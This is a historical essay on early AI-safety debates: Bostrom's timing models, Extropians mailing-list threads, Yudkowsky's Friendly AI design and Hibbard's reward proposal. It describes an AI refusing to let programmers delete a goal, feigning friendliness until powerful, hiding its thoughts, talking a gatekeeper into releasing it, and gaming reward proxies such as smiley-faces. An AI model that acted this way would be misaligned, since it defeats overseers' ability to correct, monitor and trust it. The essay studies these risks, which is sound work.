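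He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers.

Bostrom then considers the person-affecting view, which holds that only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter morally. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills but not for the people who are never born. If nobody alive at the time would live to see the stars settled, each of the world's six billion people would lose about 40 years of life on average. He calls that a large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but would not override everything else.

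The other possibility is that some people now alive will survive long enough to benefit, thanks to a Singularity or a breakthrough in life extension. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. Those people could gain billions of years of experience, so even a small chance is worth a great deal. But they benefit only if humanity avoids catastrophe and they do not die of old age first. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance speed against safety, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

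The disagreement is about ethics, and no forecast about AI can settle it. But even if a possible future life has only a millionth of the weight of a present one, each second of delay loses the equivalent of 10 million lives on Bostrom's lowest estimate, and the argument for safety still holds. To get back to 16 months per point, a person has to give future lives almost no weight, or doubt that anyone will ever settle the galaxy.

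### A timing model for people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out the person-affecting side in detail. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

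(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse. It comes from a choice between now and never, and it assumes that a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth more than a certain 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Most of the paper is about how long to wait, which is a more realistic question.

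In the basic version of that model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. Waiting pays as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the ordinary deaths that happen meanwhile, which makes the best delay

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

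If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
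| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The table doesn't show how much risk remains when the wait ends. In the 9.4-year example, the best choice under the model is to go ahead once the chance of killing everyone has fallen from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent.

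The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. That is more than three times the actual number, because death rates are low for most people now alive. With the actual rate of about 0.76 per cent, the formula gives about 20 years instead of 9.4. That is too high, since people alive today will die at higher rates as they age, so the right answer for the example probably lies between the two.

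Bostrom tries several refinements and concludes that they do not overturn the basic result, but they matter a good deal in some rows of the table. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year makes the best delay 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, immediate launch is best again, and if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best delay becomes 4.4 years. These refinements change how people value their own futures, which varies from person to person, and leave the danger from the AI the same.

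Bostrom points out that the old, the ill and the poor generally have less to lose from an early launch, so giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides for himself, while a launch would affect everyone at once, including healthy children who could safely have waited until the risk was lower.

Bostrom's practical suggestion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after a system is ready to deploy, when researchers can test the system itself. If so, it can make sense to hurry towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full use. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 included the hurry but not the pause. The suggestion depends on someone being able to stop at that point, and Bostrom says that competition leaves less room to do so. He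 also warns that a badly run pause could move development to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations, so it does not retract his 2003 argument. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote it as a vague case for acceleration despite its caveats. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

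The model implies that self-interest may not keep builders careful. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, because they could lead such people to launch sooner.

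### Who made the charge

Complacency means seeing little to fear, while recklessness means seeing the danger and going ahead anyway. No known text from 2000 to 2005 accuses immortalists or accelerationists as a group of complacency. One may well exist, since much of the debate took place on scattered forums.

The closest thing to a charge of complacency is a slightly earlier accusation of recklessness against one man. In July 1999, in an Extropians thread that had begun as "longevity vs singularity", a subscriber called den Otter described Yudkowsky's approach as creating a seed superintelligence and hoping it would be benevolent. He called this "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the Singularity.

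Den Otter thought it would be better, though still far from ideal, to develop uploading and then upload everyone involved in the project at the same moment. That March, he had answered Yudkowsky's warning that humanity would die without some superhuman intelligence very soon. "Not all of us anyway," he wrote, and he proposed a spacecraft to carry people to safety. Both plans aim mainly to keep a small group alive. His wish to survive made him more afraid of AI. Someone who hopes to live for a thousand years has more to gain from a good superintelligence than other people do, but also more to lose if there is a safer way to live that long.

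The clearest accusation against people who want AI for the sake of immortality comes from Yudkowsky's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book. He writes that some people will quietly admit to wanting personal immortality and to being willing to risk every life on the planet for a small chance of it, which he calls villainy. He does not name them, and he is describing people in the present, so the passage is not evidence about the Immortality Institute in 2004. It is also the opposite of a charge of complacency, since he presents these people as knowing how bad the odds are.

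In the same text, Yudkowsky says he was "an accelerationist" for several years before he recognised that making AI safe requires work of its own. The plan of January 2000 supports this, though he is applying the word in hindsight.

He replies to the delay argument by conceding that postponing superintelligence would lead to deaths, but says superintelligence would kill exactly the same people. He recommends medical research, narrow AI tools, and preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime. He argues that an AI capable of granting immortality could almost certainly revive someone from a well-preserved brain. If that is right, preservation could save people who die during the delay, but only if they sign up for it. The rest of his reply holds only if superintelligence is close to certain to kill everyone. At a risk of 10 or 20 per cent, it would probably not kill the people who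 would die during a delay, and the case for waiting would again depend on how quickly safety work reduces the danger.

Yudkowsky also objects that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want the families put at risk for a possible cure. He is right, but the objection applies equally to his own plan from 2000.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

The Extropians' messages are a better test of the charge of complacency than anyone's memory. For about a month from early September 2000, subscribers argued under the heading "Why would AI want to be friendly?" A few sound complacent, but most of the main participants do not. The thread cannot show how many subscribers were worried, because people who thought the question silly may have stayed out of it, but it does show that the danger was a familiar subject on the list.

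A subscriber who wrote as Zero Powers imagined himself as the AI. He wrote that he would probably find humans unworthy of his attention and feel that they were exploiting him to solve their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that an evolved human would feel this way, but that an AI need not have the capacity for such resentment. Another subscriber, xgl, agreed that self-interest was a product of evolution.

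The same reply works against hopeful predictions. Michael Lorrey expected a superintelligence to understand that it owed its existence to its creators and would need their help to become independent, much like an adolescent. Yudkowsky objected that something built by evolved creatures does not automatically share their behaviour. In 1996 he had raised this objection only against the prediction of an irritable superintelligence.

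Jon Reeves came closest to complacency. He asked what motive an AI would have to be unfriendly, since exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take a great deal of time and energy. "None," wrote Yudkowsky. The danger under discussion was that a superintelligence would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would use people "for spare parts". Reeves had assumed that an AI would have to make killing everyone a goal, but it could as easily kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

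Eugene Leitl was much gloomier. He believed that the first AI to improve itself would eliminate every rival and then spread. When Yudkowsky asked what goal would make spreading useful to it, Leitl described a process that hardly needs one. The first AI to establish itself on the network would send out altered copies, which would multiply much faster than anyone could add computers and soon compete for scarce resources. The copies that spread best would come to outnumber the rest, whatever the original was for. In a later message, Leitl said he would not bet his life on such a sudden change.

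Lorrey was betting on a slow Singularity, in which people keep adding capabilities to their own minds until the original brain is such a small part of the whole that they do not notice its death. This merger argument gave him a second reason for optimism, but it depends on human enhancement arriving well before an independent AI.

One subscriber in the exchange, Emlyn, saw two options. One was a draconian worldwide crackdown on technology, and the other was "Put on your flippers and flying goggles, it's party time!" That April, the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* magazine, in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies. Emlyn did not mention Joy, and his crackdown went much further than Joy's proposal. He added that people might be able to choose the starting conditions and guide events from there, and that this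 was one of the basic reasons for having a transhumanist movement. He also worried that an AI would have to make judgement calls, which he called "the truly dangerous part". Yudkowsky replied that this would be true of corruptible humans, but that a properly designed AI would not want to get round the spirit of its rules.

Yudkowsky did criticise the list as a whole that month, but for muddled thinking rather than complacency. On 24 September he complained that he had been explaining himself for weeks without any effect, and that nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. A supergoal is a system's ultimate aim, and a subgoal is a step towards it. Zero Powers had pictured an AI that weighs its makers' wishes against its own interests. If helping people is the supergoal, the AI has no separate interests to weigh, and it protects itself only so that it can help. When Zero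 Powers called Yudkowsky's case a "very thin line of 'what-ifs'", Yudkowsky said only that building such an AI should be doable.

The most pessimistic claim in these exchanges came in January 2001, when a subscriber wrote in a separate thread that any AI people could control would be next to useless, good for sorting rubbish or driving a car, and that "a useful AI is uncontrollable". The archived reply does not name him, but the opinion closely resembles Leitl's. Yudkowsky answered that uncontrollable does not mean unfriendly, since Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic but neither docile nor controllable. This is logically correct but not very reassuring, because if nobody can control a useful AI, its builders have to get its aims right before it becomes too capable for them to correct.

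## 2000 to 2004: Yudkowsky changes his mind and proposes Friendly AI

In 1998 Yudkowsky told his readers that people must not try to program goals into an AI, but in June 2001 he published a nearly book-length explanation of how to do it. He changed his position in stages and kept parts of the old view along the way.

### The institute and the first draft

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines, the institute wrote in its tax returns for the years up to 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organisations file these returns after the year has ended, so the word "Friendly" may not date from the founding. In 2007 the stated purpose became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and building a community of researchers. In its early years the institute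 also tried to speed up the development of AI. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language intended to help people write a superhuman AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003.

In September 2000, while the Extropians were arguing about why an AI would want to be friendly, Yudkowsky paused work on a technical paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write a small subpaper on that question. By the time Yudkowsky (2001) invited comments on a draft in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on 18 April, the subpaper had grown to 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the paper. On 14 June, the institute published its guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations for developers that Bill Hibbard would soon criticise. The finished subpaper, which gave the reasoning behind the guidelines, came out the next day.

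On 19 April, the day after he circulated the draft, Yudkowsky revised "The Singularitarian Principles". He wrote that he had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be a super-ethical one, a belief he now marked "probably true". He had also been sure that such ethics would look like kindness and love to a human, and he now marked that "unknown". He added that things had "gotten a bit more complicated" with the invention of Friendly AI.

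But if builders can choose a machine's goals, what the machine does depends on their choice as well as on what is right. Yudkowsky had not yet decided whether the builders' choice or what is right should come first. He refused to hope for endless growth for every human being if that went against the ultimate good. If there turned out to be no ultimate good, endless growth was the meaning he would choose. So in April 2001 he still ranked human wishes second to the ultimate good. He also still thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

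### Building for the worst case

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked AI designers to be cautious in the way bridge engineers are. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half the expected number of cars will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers likewise to assume that an AI could go from human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours, that nobody will be able to switch it off, that it could hide its thoughts if it tried, and that they themselves will make fundamental philosophical mistakes. He thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome anyway.

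He concluded that safeguards that work only because the AI is not very clever, or because it believes something false, may succeed for a while but will later fail completely. That rules out most of the obvious precautions, so safety depends on getting the AI's own goals right.

In 2002 he tested one of those precautions, confining the AI, by playing the AI himself and trying to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to let him out. Timelines records sessions in March and July with different gatekeepers, both of whom let him out. Two role-playing games between acquaintances are weak evidence about real machines, but they do count against taking it for granted that a person could refuse.

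### Where motives come from

When a person is punched in the nose, their blood races and their hands form fists before they have thought about it. Yudkowsky asks how a young AI would respond to a punch. It might notice that a fist had bumped into its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. An AI that knew a little more about people might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

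Hitting back is a much less obvious idea than it seems. The AI would have to work out that the attacker acted on purpose and meant to hurt "the AI", rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic. It would also have to understand that two minds can oppose each other, as chess players do, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans have a reflex for hitting back, which evolved long before they could reason. Yudkowsky argued that such reflexes are complicated machinery with many parts, which would not appear in source code by accident.

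He applied the same reasoning to selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals that centre on themselves, but a designed mind need not. On this view, an AI that cares about people has no urge to put itself first that it must suppress, and no resentment that could lead it to rebel. He thought such a mind was no more likely to start bending its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a tadpole.

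People often objected that an AI would see how useful some human instinct was, such as hitting back when attacked, and install it. Yudkowsky wrote this exchange out as a script, with blanks for the instinct and the disaster. He answered that an AI which hits back because doing so serves its goals can also see when it doesn't. Turning the behaviour into a reflex would save perhaps a millisecond and would make the AI hit back even when that went against its current goals. People need reflexes because their neurons fire about 200 times a second, but a processor that runs two billion steps a second has time to think through each case.

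In 1996 Yudkowsky had laughed at the idea of an irritable superintelligence. Now he questioned the idea of an affectionate one too. He pointed out that any AI living among rough equals has a reason to cooperate with them, even if its ultimate goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake or to exterminate humanity. But human friends also stand by each other when they gain nothing from it, and evolution had to build that tendency in. An AI without it would remain an ally only as long as it needed allies. The same argument applies to gratitude, which is also complicated and which somebody would have to build into an AI. This is a much better reply to Lorrey, who had expected a superintelligence to feel that it owed something to its creators, than the one Yudkowsky had given him on the mailing list.

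An AI with no ill will can still kill people. Yudkowsky's example is a traffic controller whose only goals are to avoid congestion and get vehicles to their destinations on time. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, because nothing in its goals counts that as bad.

The argument works well against the idea that an AI would feel resentment or gratitude, but it depends on how people make the AI. If they breed AIs in competition with one another, or copy them from human beings, the AIs might acquire human psychological machinery. Yudkowsky thought that breeding could not reproduce the human habit of self-serving belief by accident, because people would have to recreate social rivalry, politics, and something like the facial expressions that give liars away. He gave less attention to imitation. In a footnote he allowed that a fairly stupid AI might take the idea of punching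 back from human literature, but said it might equally well burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more.

### Why a mind protects its goals

In the goal system that Yudkowsky proposed, actions get their value only from the AI's supergoals, its ultimate aims. If an outcome is worth 14.81 and an action has an 83 per cent chance of bringing it about, the action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. Such an AI also has to judge changes to itself by its current goals.

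Suppose it has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3. Yudkowsky first takes an AI that regards its supergoals as correct by definition. It predicts two futures:

- If it refuses, its later self will pursue all three goals, and this future satisfies three of its three present goals.
- If it agrees, its later self will pursue only G1 and G2, and this future satisfies two of the three.

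It refuses. It does so without any fear of the programmers or any attachment to its own existence, because the comparison is enough.

Protecting one's goals is what Yudkowsky called a convergent subgoal, a step that helps with almost any ultimate aim. Becoming more capable is another, and survival usually follows from it. He also listed turning all the matter in the Solar System, including human bodies, into computing hardware. An AI would have reason to do this even if the extra hardware served its goal only slightly better, as long as no goal gave it a reason to leave things as they are. An AI whose only aim was to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, could wipe out humanity while building itself a bigger computer.

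Some goals are exceptions. An AI that only wants to do one irreversible thing has no reason to survive after doing it, and an AI whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to survive at all. Yudkowsky also insisted that these subgoals matter only when they serve the AI's goals. An AI that cares about people would see that taking them apart serves none of its goals.

This is nearly the opposite of what he believed in 1998, when he expected a machine to gradually lose arbitrary goals as it redesigned itself. His 2001 reasoning implies that a machine that is certain of its arbitrary goals will keep them through every redesign.

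Builders cannot get round this by adding rules that the machine has no reason to want. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote. He compared two alterations to an AI that can rewrite its own code. If someone replaces its sorting program with a slower one, the AI will sooner or later notice and put a fast one back. If someone adds code that makes it believe the sky is green, it will eventually notice and remove that too. It would treat a prohibition that conflicts with its goals the same way. Its builders would need a second prohibition to protect the first and a third to protect the second, and they would come to fear every improvement in the machine's intelligence.

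### Goals as guesses

An AI with bad goals will therefore defend them, so builders who expect to make mistakes need an AI that will let them correct those mistakes. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about its own supergoals. The word "Friendliness" would refer to something outside the AI, and the AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as its best guess so far. He called this external reference semantics. The AI would accept corrections to its description much as a person mapping a city does, because they want the map to match the city rather than to preserve their first sketch.

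Yudkowsky gives figures for how such an AI might interpret what its programmers say. It begins 90 per cent sure that something, X, is Friendly. It then imagines 100,000 possible cases:

| | Programmers call X Friendly | Programmers call X unFriendly | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X really is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X really is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers approve of X, the AI becomes 99.86 per cent sure that X is Friendly (72,000 out of 72,100). If they object, it becomes 99.90 per cent sure that X is not Friendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that X is Friendly rises slightly, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up when something is wrong.

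These figures show how the AI could reach a different conclusion about deleting G3. Let X be the claim that G3 belongs among its goals, and suppose that pursuing a correct goal gains one unit and pursuing a mistaken one loses one. Before anyone objects, keeping G3 has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. After the programmers object, the expected value is about 0.001 − 0.999, or −0.998, so the AI now wants to delete G3. Even before the objection, it would have wanted to remain an AI that listens to objections, since it expects most of them to be right.

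The AI even has a reason to seek correction. If it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly after asking the programmers and a 50 per cent chance otherwise, it should ask, although it doesn't know what they will say.

But the AI defers to its programmers only while it is in doubt. Suppose it begins 99.999 per cent sure that G3 is right, and its view of the programmers' reliability is unchanged. After they object, it will still be about 92 per cent sure and will keep the goal. With these figures, the programmers can't change its mind if it starts out more than about 99.99 per cent sure. That does no harm if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, people can't correct it when they most need to. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to remember that there were large parts of Friendliness it did not yet know about. This would help, but its builders would have to get that doubt right as well.

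### Whose word counts, and why

An AI that cares about its programmers' approval might find easier ways to get it. Yudkowsky illustrated this in short comic dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of them, and it refuses correction because correction would mean fewer copies. The second has a patch that makes its real goal the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. The third understands that the programmer's words matter because they usually indicate what a sane person in his place would want. It accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth remembers that it has been wrong before and that a ten-second delay matters very little compared with the Midwest, so it asks the programmer before acting.

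Yudkowsky saw that making an AI uncertain about its goals was not enough. An AI that only adjusts its goals in response to a signal will pursue whatever controls the signal. The AI also needs a correct account of why its builders' statements are evidence. In his design, the AI would treat its own code as the result of people trying to do something and sometimes failing, and it would check whether each cause in that history was legitimate.

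This is circular, because at first the AI has only the programmers' own word that it can trust them. Yudkowsky accepted the circularity and thought it harmless as long as the programmers really were reliable. If the AI later read enough about human nature to assign a 0.2 per cent chance that they were badly deluded about themselves, no assurance from them could raise its confidence in anything above 99.8 per cent. A deliberate lie would be far worse, because the AI might then doubt everything they had told it, including how to detect lies. He therefore told builders never to claim more confidence than they had.

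Yudkowsky expected a well-made AI to help with its own safeguards. If someone showed it another new, untested AI, it would recommend precautions. Since it would have no bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same ones for itself.

Yudkowsky also planned for the case where this went wrong. An AI whose goals had changed would probably pretend to be Friendly until it was powerful enough to stop. One defence was a "flight recorder", which would log every input to the machine so that people could later reconstruct any moment of its thinking and look for the first time it thought of hiding something. The AI would then have to hide from every tool people might ever invent, as well as the ones they already had. He doubted that the institute could afford a flight recorder at the start. A cheaper version would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI could not alter,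 but people would have to build it with the AI's cooperation while the AI was still trustworthy.

### What he kept of the convergence argument

Yudkowsky once wrote that the best design would leave the programmers with a single decision, whether or not the AI would be Friendly. Every team that chose Friendliness would end up with the same AI, "the Friendly AI". A perfect one would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

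This adds a condition to the convergence argument of 1996. A mind would converge only if its builders had made it want to and had given it enough correct moral knowledge to start from. The builders now have to supply the motive that Yudkowsky had once taken for granted. Careful work can therefore change the odds, whereas his old case for haste, even at poor odds, had assumed that it could not.

But he still expected the process to end in agreement. He acknowledged that some readers would think morality purely subjective and ask how moral views could converge at all. He replied that people's moral views depend partly on beliefs about facts, partly on rules of reasoning and partly on traits that all humans share. If an AI corrected the errors in each of these, he thought it "not at all unreasonable" to hope for a large degree of agreement. That may be true of many disputes. In his example,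 one party believes in driving on the left and the other on the right, but both want fewer accidents, so traffic figures could settle the matter. When people differ about what they ultimately value, however, there are no such figures, and an AI that learns from its builders may end up with its builders' values.

His policy views had changed less than his theory. In the policy section, regulation and relinquishment (giving up dangerous technologies) still have minus signs beside them, and selective support for the right projects has a plus sign.

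### How he remembered it

Yudkowsky described these years in a series of 2008 blog posts that includes "A Prodigy of Refutation", "That Tiny Note of Discord", "My Naturalistic Awakening" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". He recalled that the decisive moment came when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future towards some outcomes and away from others, whether or not it resembles a person. He then realised that if his earlier plans had succeeded, he could have destroyed the world. He said he was unsure of the order of events.

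Timelines describes Yudkowsky's "naturalistic awakening" as the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His writing from the time suggests that this is too simple. In 1998 he already feared that superintelligences might take people apart for their atoms, but he believed that if they did, they would be right. By June 2001 he was calling that outcome the builders' failure, which is the larger change. He still expected then that a well-made AI could find the correct morality even if all its makers had missed it. If he had a later awakening, it was probably about how precise the makers would have to be.

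### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Around May 2004, Yudkowsky published a new proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim for. He first called it "Collective Volition", and it became known as "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". In 2001 he had worked on the assumption that the AI should fulfil people's requests and prevent involuntary pain and death. He now proposed that it should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together.

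A thirsty man reaches for a glass of water, not knowing it is poisoned. An AI that gives him what he asks for will kill him, but one that works out what he would want if he knew about the poison will bring him another glass. The proposal applies this reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions, including what people would want after long thought about their values and long argument with one another. The AI would act where people's answers agreed and leave the matter open where they conflicted or where it could not predict them.

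The new aim is defined by facts about people, so it does not depend on whether morality is objective. If there are moral truths that people would accept on reflection, the AI would act on them anyway, but it would still have a definite aim if there were none. Intelligence alone would not make a mind find this aim compelling, so the builders have to make the AI pursue it.

The proposal would also give the programmers' opinions no more weight than anyone else's. If every team built the same thing, nobody would have much reason to race for the chance to impose their own values. But a government that doubted whether its rivals were really extrapolating everyone's wishes would have as much reason to race as before.

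Bostrom later pointed out that the proposal leaves several choices open and that the result would depend on them. One is whose wishes to extrapolate, including whether to count embryos or people with severe dementia. If only humans count, the result might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. The programmers would have to settle such questions before the extrapolation begins, so they would regain some influence over the result.

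Builders could instead make the AI want to do whatever is morally right and leave it to find out what that is. This is very close to Yudkowsky's original hope, except that the builders supply the motive. But if there are no moral truths to find, the AI has nothing to aim for. Builders could also combine the two approaches, so that the AI follows humanity's extrapolated wishes except where they are morally impermissible.

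## 2001 to 2010: AI builders who expected a good outcome, and the replies

Yudkowsky told AI designers to plan for the worst case. Several other people who were building or planning advanced AI agreed that it could wipe out humanity, but they thought they could manage the danger with methods people already understood, such as training, regulation and experiment.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

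Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that builders should make machines safe by choosing what rewards them. He had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. In "Super-intelligent machines", a 2001 journal paper, he proposed two steps. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then permanently fix the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and human unhappiness would punish them.

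Hibbard preferred this to Asimov's Laws, which he thought had ambiguities that nobody could resolve. A rule restrains a machine whose goals may conflict with it, whereas a reward shapes the goals themselves. In a message to SL4, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003; SIAI is the Singularity Institute), Hibbard also wrote that values and intelligence are independent, an early statement of the idea behind the orthogonality thesis. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that builders had to supply the motive, but disagreed about how to supply it and who the builders would be.

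Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused the institute of ignoring politics. In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also thought they were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. The owners would reward the AIs for making profits or increasing political and military power. A researcher with a breakthrough would publish or sell it, or a government would seize it. Hibbard expected the dangerous AIs to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

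He also complained that the guidelines let programmers, or the AI itself, decide what words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" meant, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. His own proposal has a similar gap, because a company could train its happiness detector on the faces of customers who had just bought something.

Hibbard saw three possible policies: ban AI, leave it alone, or regulate it. He thought a ban was impossible because people would want the wealth that each advance created, and outlaws would build AI anyway. He put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1 if it was not regulated. He wanted an agency to monitor development and require designers to show that their machines were safe, as makers of other dangerous products have to.

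He answered the usual objections. One was that regulation might let secret projects win by slowing honest ones. He replied that a secret project would have to hide its computers and staff, while the honest ones could have a government effort like the Manhattan Project behind them. Another was that the machines might become too clever for the inspectors to understand. His answer was that safe AIs could design their successors and check one another's work. This depends heavily on the first generation, because if the early machines share an unnoticed flaw, they may well approve it in the next ones.

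Regulation could remove the worry only if the warning came before the danger, and Hibbard thought it would. He expected real machine intelligence to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades later, because judgement takes a lot of experience to learn. He expected the public to see intelligent machines, become frightened and demand action. He conceded that regulation would come too late if everything happened too quickly for that. The public would also have to prevail over the richest organisations in the world, other countries would have to cooperate, and the agency would need to know which values were safe.

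### The smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft paper on AI as a threat to human existence. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and predicted that a machine built that way would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that read human expressions better than people do, and that no molecular picture would fool it.

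Yudkowsky (2008) answered at length in *Magical Categories*, beginning with a possibly untrue story whose source he had never managed to trace. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on 100 others they had kept back, and it classified every one correctly. In the Army's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

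The researchers could have checked for this if they had thought of it, but the difficulty is more general. Suppose objects differ in only three yes-or-no features, so that there are eight possible objects. If a concept is any way of sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile", there are 2⁸, or 256, concepts. After a trainer labels four of the objects, 2⁴, or 16, concepts still fit every label. Any unlabelled object is a smile under eight of these concepts and not a smile under the other eight, so the labels alone don't help the learner classify it.

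A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. A learner settles on one concept because of its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. People have similar biases, which is presumably why a child needs so few examples to learn what a smile is, but a machine's biases may be very different.

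In Yudkowsky's version, the training set has three human smiles labeled as positive examples, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled as negative. The machine later comes across a molecular smiley-face. One concept that fits all the training examples includes it, and another excludes it. A more intelligent machine still couldn't tell from the pictures which concept the trainer meant, because they don't contain that information.

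By then Hibbard had given his main answer, in the email exchange of June 2006. He thought Yudkowsky was imagining a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a person, and he called the scenario inconsistent. He argued that people agree about categories well enough to understand one another, and that almost everyone agrees a molecular smiley-face is not a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do, he wrote, if its learning was rewarded for agreeing with them.

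Hibbard is right that a mind able to rearrange the galaxy would know what people mean by a smile. But it could still be dangerous, because in the 2001 design the reward comes from a detector that the builders fixed before the machine became that capable. The machine could understand that people don't consider molecular faces to be smiles and still make them, because the detector registers them as smiles.

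Hibbard had already changed this part of the design. He now wanted the machine to keep learning what human happiness is, guided by people's agreement. He was not convinced that a fixed detector had to fail, but he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky thought the change only moved the problem, because a machine built to seek agreement would produce whatever it classed as agreement, which might be tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Good job!" Hibbard's answer includes a condition that covers this case only if the machine's idea of agreeing with people is correct.

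Hibbard also listed other requirements. The machine should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number, such as by averaging. It should also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed all this as rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic, which was a little unfair, since the list shows that Hibbard had thought carefully about perverse results. But each rule closes a loophole he had noticed, and a superintelligence might find others.

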